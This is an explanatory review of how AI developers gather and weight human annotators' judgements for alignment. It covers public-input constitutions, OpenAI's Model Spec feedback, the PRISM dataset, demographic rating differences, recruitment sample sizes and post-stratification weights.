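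Coyne mainly advises collecting separate data for each dimension of a response, instead of one overall judgement, and giving annotators a role that suits each dimension. They provide evidence about facts when they judge whether a stated dose of medicine is correct, and evidence about community standards when they judge whether to repeat offensive words from popular songs. The company may decide for itself whether its model sounds excited or neutral, because it has a legitimate interest in its product's tone. Coyne gives annotators the role of authority on whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne grants that who won is a matter of fact, but thinks that refusing to say raises issues of democratic legitimacy. A risk is that a representative panel could vote to withhold a fact that users need.

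Evaluating the reply to the grieving daughter can be split up in a similar way. A few knowledgeable Catholics can check whether it describes the funeral Mass correctly. Finding out whether its tone would seem cold in her community requires a sample of people from that community. The company can decide how long the reply should be. People disagree about whether an assistant should bring up religion with a mourner who has not mentioned it, so a company could ask a representative body to decide. Only some of these judgments need a broad pool, and a company that collects one overall preference from each annotator cannot tell which ones.

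Separate pipelines cost more, though Anthropic's separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness show that developers already do some of this. Someone also has to weigh the dimensions against each other when the more accurate reply is colder. Coyne points out that a single reward already contains a hidden weighting of this kind, and that developers can also ask whether the weighting should extend their own judgement, rest on evidence or come from people with authority.

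### Can annotators hold authority?

An obvious objection to the authority role is that people whom a company pays by the task have no mandate from anyone. Coyne agrees that a lone annotator has none, but thinks a group can acquire authority if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the company consents.

Raters' dependence on the company seems a bigger difficulty than their pay, since courts pay jurors too. A juror keeps her seat when she disagrees with the judge, whereas InstructGPT's screening counted disagreement with the researchers against an applicant. Coyne answers that an organisation can delegate power to a body it has created and then let it act independently, as governments do with independent agencies. But the law often protects such agencies from the governments that set them up, while a company can usually ignore a panel whose answer it dislikes.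 Drawing panels by lot from existing raters could make the selection random, but it would not commit the company to obeying them.

It also matters who chooses the panel. Coyne's example of the authority role in practice is "jury learning", a 2022 method by Mitchell Gordon and others that models each annotator and lets a practitioner choose which groups should determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions. Making this choice explicit is better than hiding it in an average, but the practitioner who picks the jury keeps much of the power. Random selection also requires a population to select from. A representative sample of Americans has some claim to speak for Americans about a joke, but it is hard to see what authority it would have over users in Lagos.

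A majority can also be unjust. Suppose a joke mocks a faith held by 10% of a country, and all of its members object while everyone else finds the joke harmless. A perfectly representative panel would approve it by nine to one, and would approve similar jokes too. Many people think majority rule gives even the losers a reason to comply, but Coyne notes that this is more plausible when they have other chances to be in the majority, and a small religious group may have few. Coyne allows for extra weight by group membership and adds that a panel's discretion can be limited, since its verdict still has to be a reasonable view of what counts as harmful. But someone has to set the weights and judge what is reasonable, and if the designers do it, they regain some of the authority. For jokes about a minority, evidence from its members about the harm may protect them better than a vote in which they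 are outnumbered.

### Are preferences the right material?

Coyne asks what developers should make of people's judgements about outputs, whereas Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to using preferences as the target at all. They start from a model of choice called Boltzmann rationality, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to any number of options. It assumes that a person tries to pick the option with the highest utility, or value to that person, but sometimes makes mistakes. If a developer fits one utility function to all the annotators, a pool where 30% prefer the religious reply looks the same as one person who picks the wrong reply 30% of the time.

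Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this picture is inadequate even for a single person. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of their choices omits the meaning of the concepts behind those choices, such as kindness or respect. Representing preferences as a single utility also requires that people can trade off every value against every other. Preferences change over time and between contexts, which makes them a poor target for an assistant used for almost any task. When developers combine many people's preferences, they also risk confusion by treating a judgement about one norm ("this is offensive") as an overall preference ("I would rather not see this"). Coyne's separate dimensions would remove some of that confusion, but would not answer the objection that preferences rest on underlying reasons and values.

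Their alternative is to align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and to have everyone with a stake in that role negotiate and agree on the standards. A bereavement service run by a Catholic hospital could then routinely offer prayer, while a general assistant might wait for the mourner to mention her faith. With standards that differ by system, no single set of preferences would have to represent all of humanity.

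Negotiation might protect minorities better than averaging, because a minority whose agreement is required can refuse terms that the majority would otherwise impose. This power could also produce deadlock, or standards so general that everyone can accept them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda, not a finished procedure. It would reduce the need for broad annotator pools only by requiring broad participation in the negotiation.

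Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built and tested a procedure. They define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, excluding anything that matters only as a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for one that is open and allows intimate conversation, but only the intimacy reflects a value. On this definition, "honesty" covers several values. One person attends to how strong the evidence for a claim is, another to how a listener might misunderstand it, and another to whether the words feel true to herself.

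The study recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot: a Christian girl asks what to do about a pregnancy, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, and someone asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The procedure then had three steps:

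1. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the answer should take into account. If someone offered a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had attended to. It summarised the result on a "values card", which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants arrived at a card.
2. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another in a given context, such as advising someone in distress. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
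3. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the resulting network a moral graph. It had 85 values and 100 arrows, and they ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages by their links.

PageRank gives a value more credit for beating values that have beaten others, so a value can rise without being the most popular. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, in 22% of those conversations, was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is only one value in one scenario, but it suggests how a minority with relevant experience could prevail without anyone naming its members as experts. The result also depended on having those participants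 in the pool.

About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also tested a rival procedure, in which the public votes on principles, with equivalent samples. Their own procedure scored higher on every question they considered relevant to legitimacy.

The main weakness is the stories. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they do not know how much a convincing story can sway people. The arrows would be much better evidence if participants had also read stories running in the opposite direction and rejected them. A majority vote also decides each arrow, so minorities can still be outvoted. The researchers left out conflicts they could not resolve, about 4% of cases. They had not yet tested the process in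 countries with very different cultures or found out whether users would prefer a model trained on the graph.

### Asking the public for principles

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles and a language model chooses which of two responses fits a principle better. These choices replace annotators' labels. AI feedback costs much less than human feedback, and Coyne cites early studies in which it did as well or better on benchmarks. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that people can understand and debate a list of principles more easily than thousands of opaque choices by crowdworkers. But as long as the company writes the list, the method still extends the company's own judgment, using a model instead of annotators.

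Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried asking the public to write a constitution for an AI model. About 1,000 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, helped to "pick rules for our AI Chatbot" (Anthropic, 2023). They used Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's, and contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, or about 34 votes per statement. *C3AI* (2025) recounts that the researchers selected statements by their votes, then grouped and rewrote them by hand into 75 principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that four of its authors did this conversion together, so they decided how the public's statements should read as instructions to a model.

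The researchers then trained one model on the public constitution and compared it with one trained on a standard constitution. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that the two performed about equally and that the public model was less biased, particularly about disability and physical appearance. This suggests that public input need not make a model worse. It does not show that the model served people with different values. Testing that would require asking those people to judge its answers.

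The process was also better at finding agreement than at representing disagreement. Participants agreed on most statements, but Polis identified two separate opinion groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the outcome as a kind of majority rule. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a somewhat different rule, which favours statements supported across groups over those with the most votes overall. That rule gives a minority more protection, but tends to select statements too vague for anyone to reject. Their examples include "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". Statements on which the two groups disagreed would have had little chance of becoming principles, although a pluralist most needs guidance on those disagreements.

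OpenAI took a different approach with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. By February 2025, it had run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In the larger project that followed, it inferred rules from people's judgements of particular cases. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four responses to each of between five and 20 prompts on which people's values might differ, and gave reasons. OpenAI had generated three of the four responses to reflect different opinions about the best answer.

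OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI says probably influenced its interpretation of the Spec. The 80% figure is therefore weaker support for the Spec than it appears, since some of the agreement may come from previous annotators rather than the text.

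Where participants and the ranking model disagreed, OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec in two ways. First, a reasoning model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. Second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' stated reasons supported them. The researcher found that participants would want the model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But the researcher's method would not scale to many more participants.

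A vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), lists some of the outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic or politician, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. Many participants favoured allowing more tailored political content, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this eventually, but postponed it to do more work on safeguards.

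These decisions were defensible, since participants saw one conversation at a time and had no reason to think about mass manipulation. They also show that OpenAI treated the participants as a source of evidence and kept the authority to decide. It did not ask them whether its final proposals matched what they meant. It also focused on preferences that the participants shared, and left to future research the disagreements where no single default would satisfy everyone.

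### Public input in 2026

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) returned to those disagreements using data from the same participants. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants had rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning the data, OpenAI published about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while the core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Its creators warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives in the pool.

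One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, some participants want the answer to include Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice, while others want no moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The core version leaves out the request for Islamic context and requires a neutral tone, cited economic facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. These four criteria are all reasonable, but a reader who saw only them would not know that anyone had wanted something else.

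In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. When comparing two responses, they preferred the one that scored higher on the written criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking of each pair about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore captured the average preference better than individual preferences, partly because people disagreed and no single score can match them all. The 60% figure is more relevant to developers who want to serve people with different preferences.

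Public input is now one of several influences on the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input have led to many changes since the first version in 2024. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. In Coyne's terms, the public provides evidence and the document extends OpenAI's judgement. This combination is coherent if OpenAI describes it that way, but it gives the public no authority.

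### Who applies the principle

Even if the public agreed on every principle, someone would still have to apply the principles to particular cases. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs something like case law to interpret it. It also argues that a more intelligent model would still need this guidance, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade off values. The Spec therefore includes examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. Each example settles what a principle requires in one case, and OpenAI's staff choose the examples.

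In Constitutional AI, a model does most of the interpreting. Coyne suggests that its understanding of a word such as "harmful" comes from the text it learned from, and may reflect moral reasoning, community standards or both. If the model has also trained on preference data, the judgements of earlier annotators shape its interpretation too, even when a company has replaced its annotators with a constitution that a thousand people helped to write.

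In one example from *CoVal*, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay" without saying what those beliefs are. One core criterion requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. Another requires a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions. A version of GPT-5 gave the parent a script with a blank space for the family's belief, followed by advice to treat everyone kindly. Hitzig and colleagues scored it as meeting both criteria. A conservative parent might object to the first criterion itself. A gay reader might say that leaving a blank affirms nothing, so the wording of the criterion does not settle whether the answer meets it.

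More specific principles leave less room for interpretation. *C3AI* cites earlier work in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made a model fairly harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. But in early 2025 it noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. OpenAI has since released a set of test scenarios for the Model Spec, partly to check whether models interpret the document as the company intended. The tests can show where a model departs from OpenAI's interpretation, but not whether many users would reject that interpretation.

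Developers could test that separately by giving the same principle and the same pairs of replies to people from different groups, asking which reply follows the principle better, and comparing their answers with those of the model that applies it. If the groups and the model mostly agree, the principle can replace much of the groups' labelling. If the groups choose differently, as Britons and Brazilians might under an instruction to respect the user's freedom, developers could write a narrower rule, such as "mention prayer only if the mourner has mentioned her faith". To know whether that rule is good, they would have to ask mourners of different faiths and of none to judge the replies it produces.

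## Recruiting a broader pool

To recruit a broader pool of annotators, a developer must decide which population the pool should represent, such as a country's residents, the product's users or everyone the model affects. It can sample that population at random or set quotas for particular groups. With a fixed budget, it can recruit a few people in each of many countries or many people in a few countries. It must also choose the language of the task and where to recruit, which is usually an online platform where workers have already signed up.

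### How many people a small group needs

Suppose a religious minority forms 2% of a country's population and a developer recruits 500 residents at random. About 10 of them will belong to the minority, though the number could easily be as low as 4 or as high as 16. If 6 of 10 prefer the reply that mentions prayer, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.30

or 30 percentage points in either direction. The true share could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, so the developer still doesn't know which reply most of the minority prefers. With a quota of 100 members and the same 60% preference, the margin shrinks to about 10 points, which is just enough to conclude that a majority favours prayer. Reaching 100 members by random recruitment would take about 5,000 people.

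The quota reduces accuracy elsewhere only slightly. If the developer keeps the total at 500, it still has 400 people from the rest of the population. If it then weights the minority back down to 2%, the margin of error for the whole country rises from 4.3 points to 4.7.

The sample size in these formulas is the number of people, not the number of ratings. Ten annotators who each judge 50 pairs of replies produce 500 judgements, but the extra judgements mostly add information about those ten people. The formulas also assume that the annotators from each group are a random sample of that group. People who sign up for paid online tasks are not a random sample, and hiring more of them doesn't remove the resulting bias.

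How many people a developer needs also depends on its aim. To cover the range of reasonable answers, it may need only one or two members of the minority. A random sample of 40 people, the number of contractors InstructGPT had, would have a 55% chance of including at least one member of the minority, and a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance. To judge whether a model adopts the minority's perspective faithfully, the developer needs a quota of people from that minority. If it needs the right proportions, it can restore them by weighting the responses afterwards.

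### Many countries, one platform

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to cover many countries while sampling two of them in depth. They used Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. In Britain and the United States they used samples matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, which required at least 300 people per sample. Elsewhere they ran 33 country studies, with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar number of participants and balanced men and women where possible. Without those quotas, Prolific's many workers in Europe and North America would have dominated the sample.

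In an initial survey, participants described their religion and ethnicity in their own words, wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave, and rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their own values, with ratings that averaged 54 and varied widely.

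The researchers then asked participants to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. They received no guidelines for judging answers. In total, 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations. Because each rating is linked to a participant's profile, researchers can look up what Muslims or Catholics preferred, which they cannot do with the published figures on the InstructGPT and Anthropic annotators.

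The sample is much smaller in countries other than Britain and the United States. Those two supplied at least 600 people, which left at most 900 for the 33 country studies, or an average of 27 each. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 18 points. Kirk and colleagues therefore grouped countries into regions, but 94% of the participants in their "Middle East" group were from Israel, and all the North Americans outside the United States were Canadian. A developer that used the "Middle East" group to learn what Egyptians or Iranians prefer would mostly learn what Israelis prefer. A single quota for "Asian" annotators can hide differences among Asian communities in the same way.

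The pool still skews white, Western and educated. This is partly because of the two census-matched samples, which researchers can drop or shrink. The effects of language and platform are harder to remove. Kirk and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers, and 99% of the text in the dataset is in English. Where English is a second language, the fluency requirement probably selects people with more schooling and more exposure to foreign media. All participants were active internet users who chose to do an hour's paid work about AI, and only 10% were completely unfamiliar with language models. The bereaved daughter's grandmother, who may know her community's mourning customs best, is unlikely to be in such a pool.

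Offering the task in more languages would reach more people, but translation can change what the task measures. This may have happened when Brazilians failed to match any act to the Portuguese phrase for "a varied life". A developer can test for such changes by having bilingual people do the task in both languages.

### Whether groups prefer different models

A difference between two groups' ratings in PRISM might reflect the topics they raised rather than their tastes. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, for example, and women talked more than men about gender. But people with different backgrounds asked many of the same questions. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?", and Kirk and colleagues found that individuals still disagreed about answers when they asked the same question.

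To compare groups, the researchers used the opening turns of 6,669 conversations by 1,246 participants who had each held equal numbers of the three kinds of conversation. They compared every pair of models that answered the same message, counting ratings within five points of each other as a tie. They then ranked the models with a method related to PageRank, the algorithm that Klingefjord and colleagues used to rank values.

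The ranking of the 21 models changed with the participants' region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall. The smallest Llama 2 model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. The ranking also changed with the topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did very well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 showed the reverse pattern.

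Some of the regional movement is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models had fairly similar scores, so chance could easily reorder them. A regional group of about that size would move some models up or down even if its members had the same preferences as everyone else. The differences also may not concern values. In contests between particular models, participants preferred longer answers and marked down refusals, though such features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings. A model could rank lower in a region because it refuses the questions people there ask, which the developer might fix without hiring more annotators.

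### What happens to people left out of the sample

Kirk and colleagues' third case study addresses recruitment most directly. They simulated a panel that chooses one of the 21 models for everyone, then measured how well that choice suited people who were not necessarily on the panel. They measured welfare by the average rating people gave the chosen model and by how often people rated it highest when it was among the models they saw.

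The researchers formed seven kinds of panel. Four consisted of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random from a census-matched sample. The other three consisted of 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 or over. Each panel picked the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers repeated the draws many times and recorded the resulting welfare of the whole sample, of people who were not men, of people who were not white, and of people under 45. They did this separately for Britain and the United States.

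Small panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. For the US population as a whole, panels of 100 men also did worse than mixed panels of 100. For any target average rating, the mixed panels were at least as likely to choose a model that reached it. Drawing a panel from only one group generally lowered the welfare of people outside that group.

The all-white panels appeared to choose models that suited the US population as a whole better than the mixed panels' choices did, but those models suited people who were not white less well. One possible explanation is that most of the population was white, so an all-white panel found the majority's favourite more reliably than a mixed panel of the same size. A company that judged its recruitment by the average satisfaction of all users might therefore conclude that a broader pool had made its model worse. It would have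 to report satisfaction separately for each group to see the benefit.

No panel could have satisfied everyone. Even the best choice for Americans was the favourite of only 45% of the participants who saw it alongside other models (typically three), though that is well above the 25% expected by chance.

The panels could also choose only among models that companies had already trained. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers therefore can't see what groups would think of a wider range of behaviour. Some values may also barely show up in PRISM's ratings, however varied the raters are. The case study shows that the choice of judges affects which existing model wins, but it doesn't test what happens when a developer trains a model on their judgements.

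### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did train models in this way in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. The responses came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Everyone rated responses from the same set of 1,761, in English or German, so differences between groups could not come from choosing different topics.

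The researchers then estimated the effect of each demographic attribute while holding the others constant. They report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that ratings for emotional awareness were 27% higher from conservatives than from liberals and 44% higher from Black participants than from white participants. These percentages describe differences in odds, not in the ratings themselves. If a woman has a 50% chance of rating a response above a given point on the toxicity scale, a man with the same profile has about a 45% chance. For emotional awareness, a 50% chance for a liberal corresponds to about 56% for a conservative, and a 50% chance for a white participant corresponds to about 59% for a Black participant. These differences are real, but the groups' ratings overlap a great deal.

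Country had no statistically significant effect on any of the five ratings, while gender, age, politics and ethnicity each affected at least one. For these prompts, a developer with raters only in Germany or only in the United States would probably have gained more from recruiting conservatives there than from recruiting raters in the other country. That may not be true of less similar countries. Both samples underrepresented conservatives and older people. Only 19% of participants called themselves conservative or rather conservative, and 4% were over 60.

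In the training experiment, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven small models with DPO on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers about 5 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on white participants' ratings also gave such answers more often than those trained on Black participants' ratings, by a similar margin.

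The experiment shows that a group's ratings affect the model, but it does not show that Black or conservative annotators make models less caring, or that a model trained on a group's ratings serves that group better. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, rather than people from each group, to judge the trained models, and checked it against two human experts on 50 responses, with 85% agreement. If Black participants mean something different by emotional awareness, a model that had learned their standard could score badly with a judge that applies another. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) makes this plausible, because it found that open-weight language models used as judges came closest to the ratings of white, college-educated annotators when the prompt mentioned no demographic group.

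### Group differences beside technical choices

Ali and colleagues also varied how they recorded and combined the ratings, and concluded that these choices had stronger effects than the choice of raters. Preserving every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and a five-point scale reduced it 22% more than a binary one. These percentages are hard to compare with a gap of 0.035 between men's and women's models, so the table gives all the differences in points on the same toxicity scale.

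| Comparison | Difference in toxicity | Equal numbers of ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 | Yes |
| Five-point scale or three-point | 0.017 | Yes |
| Five-point scale or binary | 0.044 | No, the binary version left out neutral ratings |
| All ratings or their average | 0.013 | No, averaging left one label per response |
| All ratings or majority vote | 0.084 | No, voting left one label per response |
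| All ratings or full consensus | 0.203 | No, only unanimous responses remained |

In these units, the effect of a binary scale is only slightly larger than the effect of choosing men or women. The effects of majority voting and consensus are clearly larger, but both methods also left the researchers with less training data. They had 5,475 toxicity ratings when they kept them all, and at most 1,761 labels when they combined the ratings for each response. Participants disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so requiring full consensus would have left only about 250. Some of the apparent benefit of preserving disagreement may therefore come from having a larger dataset.

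The amount of data cannot explain everything, because averaging also left one label per response and did almost as well as keeping every rating. Using one person's rating for each response did much worse, about as badly as majority voting. This similarity makes sense because a majority vote often amounted to picking one person's opinion. Each response had about three raters using a five-point scale, so all three would often give different ratings, and the researchers broke ties at random. Using several people's ratings of each response seems to have helped. Averaging those ratings instead of keeping them separate made little difference to reducing toxicity, although it hides which groups disagreed.

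The comparison therefore gives a developer no good reason to improve its rating scale instead of its recruitment. The researchers held the amount of data equal when they compared groups, but not in the comparisons that produced the largest technical effects. Reducing toxicity is also a goal most people share to some extent. A better rating scale can help a model reach that goal, but it cannot add the preferences of people who never took part.

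### How much a profile reveals about a person

Members of the same demographic group generally do not judge alike, which makes recruiting by group less effective. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both men and women.

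*PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people judge the harmfulness of AI, supports the same conclusion. It reports that 10 of 13 demographic and psychological traits significantly predicted people's ratings, but that the traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Allowing traits to interact, so that education could matter more for one group than another, raised this to about 7%. Most of the variation was between prompts, since some requests are more dangerous than others whoever is judging. This limited how much traits could explain, so the 2% figure understates how much they matter to disagreements between people.

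In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can use demographics to predict individual judgements. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating, using the kind of architecture developers use for reward models. One version received only the text, another received the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text plus an ID number unique to the rater.

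When the model was tested on new texts but familiar raters, demographics improved its predictions a little, ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to ID numbers brought no further gain. When it was tested on raters outside its training data, demographics hardly improved its predictions. Orlikowski and colleagues explain the contrast by showing that the benefit came mostly from raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. If only one rater was a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, the model could use that description to identify her, as it would an ID number. It would then learn how she rated but almost nothing about how similar women would rate.

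There is some evidence on the other side. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and others in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse, and they suggest that the result may depend on the dataset. Their own data covered only four attributes and only Americans, so religion, politics and nationality might predict ratings better. They also cite research in which demographic effects were strongest when the text was about the rater's own group, as when gay and lesbian people rated homophobic comments. Most of the tweets and emails in their datasets were probably not about the rater's group.

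Similar averages can also be misleading. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people, mostly British and American, to choose between two actions in about 2,300 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a frightened manager should admit her fear to her team. Ten people judged each dilemma. Raters from England and raters from the United States both chose the more assertive action 49% of the time and the more empathetic action 42% of the time. Men and women differed by at most two points on any of the four traits studied. The largest gap between sizeable groups was in empathy, where raters under 35 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time and older raters 41% or 42%.

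Taubenfeld and colleagues interpret this as a sign that preferences are fairly stable across groups. But these are averages over all the dilemmas, and groups with the same average can disagree about individual cases. If one group wants frankness about a death and tact about a failed exam, and another wants the reverse, each will choose frankness half the time. Occhipinti and colleagues give a small example from a dataset in which four men and four women rated the same crude comment about laws on women's bodies. The men and women gave the same average rating, but all the men chose moderate ratings, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. We can't generalize about men and women from eight people, but a company that checked only the averages would have missed this disagreement. To show that groups agree, researchers need enough raters from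 each group on the same item, and ten people per dilemma are too few.

### What this implies for recruitment

A trait can predict individuals' choices poorly and still affect which reply a model is trained towards. Suppose 43% of one group and 57% of another, equally large group prefer the reply that mentions prayer. Knowing which group someone belongs to would explain only about 2% of the variation in their choices, and a guess based on it would be wrong 43% of the time. But a pool drawn entirely from one group would train a model towards the reply that most people in the other did not choose. The weak predictions in *PluriHarms* and *Beyond Demographics* are compatible with differences of this size.

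A company should not infer what a user wants from demographic labels such as her age and ethnicity, or treat one or two recruits as representatives of everyone who shares their profile. Because people within a group vary so much, the company needs dozens of annotators from that group before it can say what the group prefers.

Where possible, developers should select annotators for whatever bears directly on the judgement. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexist language in which raters' attitudes towards the subject mattered more than their demographics. For replies to mourners, a screening survey could ask applicants whether they pray, whether they have helped to arrange a funeral, and which customs they followed. This would find suitable judges more efficiently than a quota by nationality. It may also be easier for a company that cannot legally hire by demographic criteria, as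 OpenAI found with InstructGPT, though questions about religion can also raise legal problems. Applicants might lie to qualify for paid work, so a developer should ask for details that outsiders would be unlikely to know.

Demographic recruitment remains useful when the developer does not know which attitudes matter. Annotators with different life experiences can raise objections that nobody thought to ask about in a screening survey. If the annotators are supposed to hold authority, in Coyne's sense, they must represent the public whether or not their demographics predict their answers. Recording their demographics also lets the developer find out later which groups its model serves badly.

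Before paying for a much larger pool, a developer can run a pilot. It could recruit 100 people from a group it suspects is missing and ask them to judge the same pairs of replies as 100 of its existing annotators. It should compare the results prompt by prompt, because a large disagreement about bereavement can disappear in an average over hundreds of requests to draft emails. With groups this size, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points on a single pair could be due to chance. In a test with many pairs, chance will also produce a few larger gaps, so the developer should repeat the surprising ones with new people.

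If new and existing annotators make similar choices, the existing pool is probably adequate for that kind of prompt. If their choices differ, the developer should check whether the existing pool already includes people who choose as the new annotators do, because giving those people more weight may be enough.

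## Reweighting the pool you already have

Surveys rarely reach a perfect cross-section of the public. Pollsters usually correct for this after the interviews with post-stratification, which weights respondents so that each group counts in proportion to its share of a target population. Developers can weight annotators the same way. This costs much less than recruiting because it requires no new annotations, but it only adjusts the influence of people already in the pool.

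### From population shares to weights

The developer first divides the annotators into strata, which are groups defined by traits such as age, education or religion. For each stratum it looks up the share of the target population that belongs to it, P, usually in a census or a large survey. It then works out the stratum's share of the annotator pool, S, and gives each annotator in the stratum the weight

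w = P / S

If a pool has 900 graduates and 100 non-graduates but the population is half and half, each graduate gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each non-graduate gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Each group's weights then add up to 500.

If 30% of the graduates and 60% of the non-graduates prefer the reply to the grieving daughter that mentions prayer, its support is 33% without weights and 45% with them. Weighting shrinks the secular reply's lead in reward from 0.71 points to 0.20, and fine-tuning magnifies this difference. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives both replies equally often, the optimal model's odds of giving the secular reply rather than the other fall from about 1,200 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The model still favours the secular reply because weights only shift the single compromise that the reward model learns.

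The price is precision. A hundred people now supply half of the result, so their individual quirks matter more. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish measures the loss:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5² ≈ 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,778 ≈ 360. The weighted pool is about as informative as 360 people drawn at random from the population, and the margin of error grows from 3 percentage points to 5. That loss of precision is worth accepting if the weights remove an error of 12 points, but not if they remove none.

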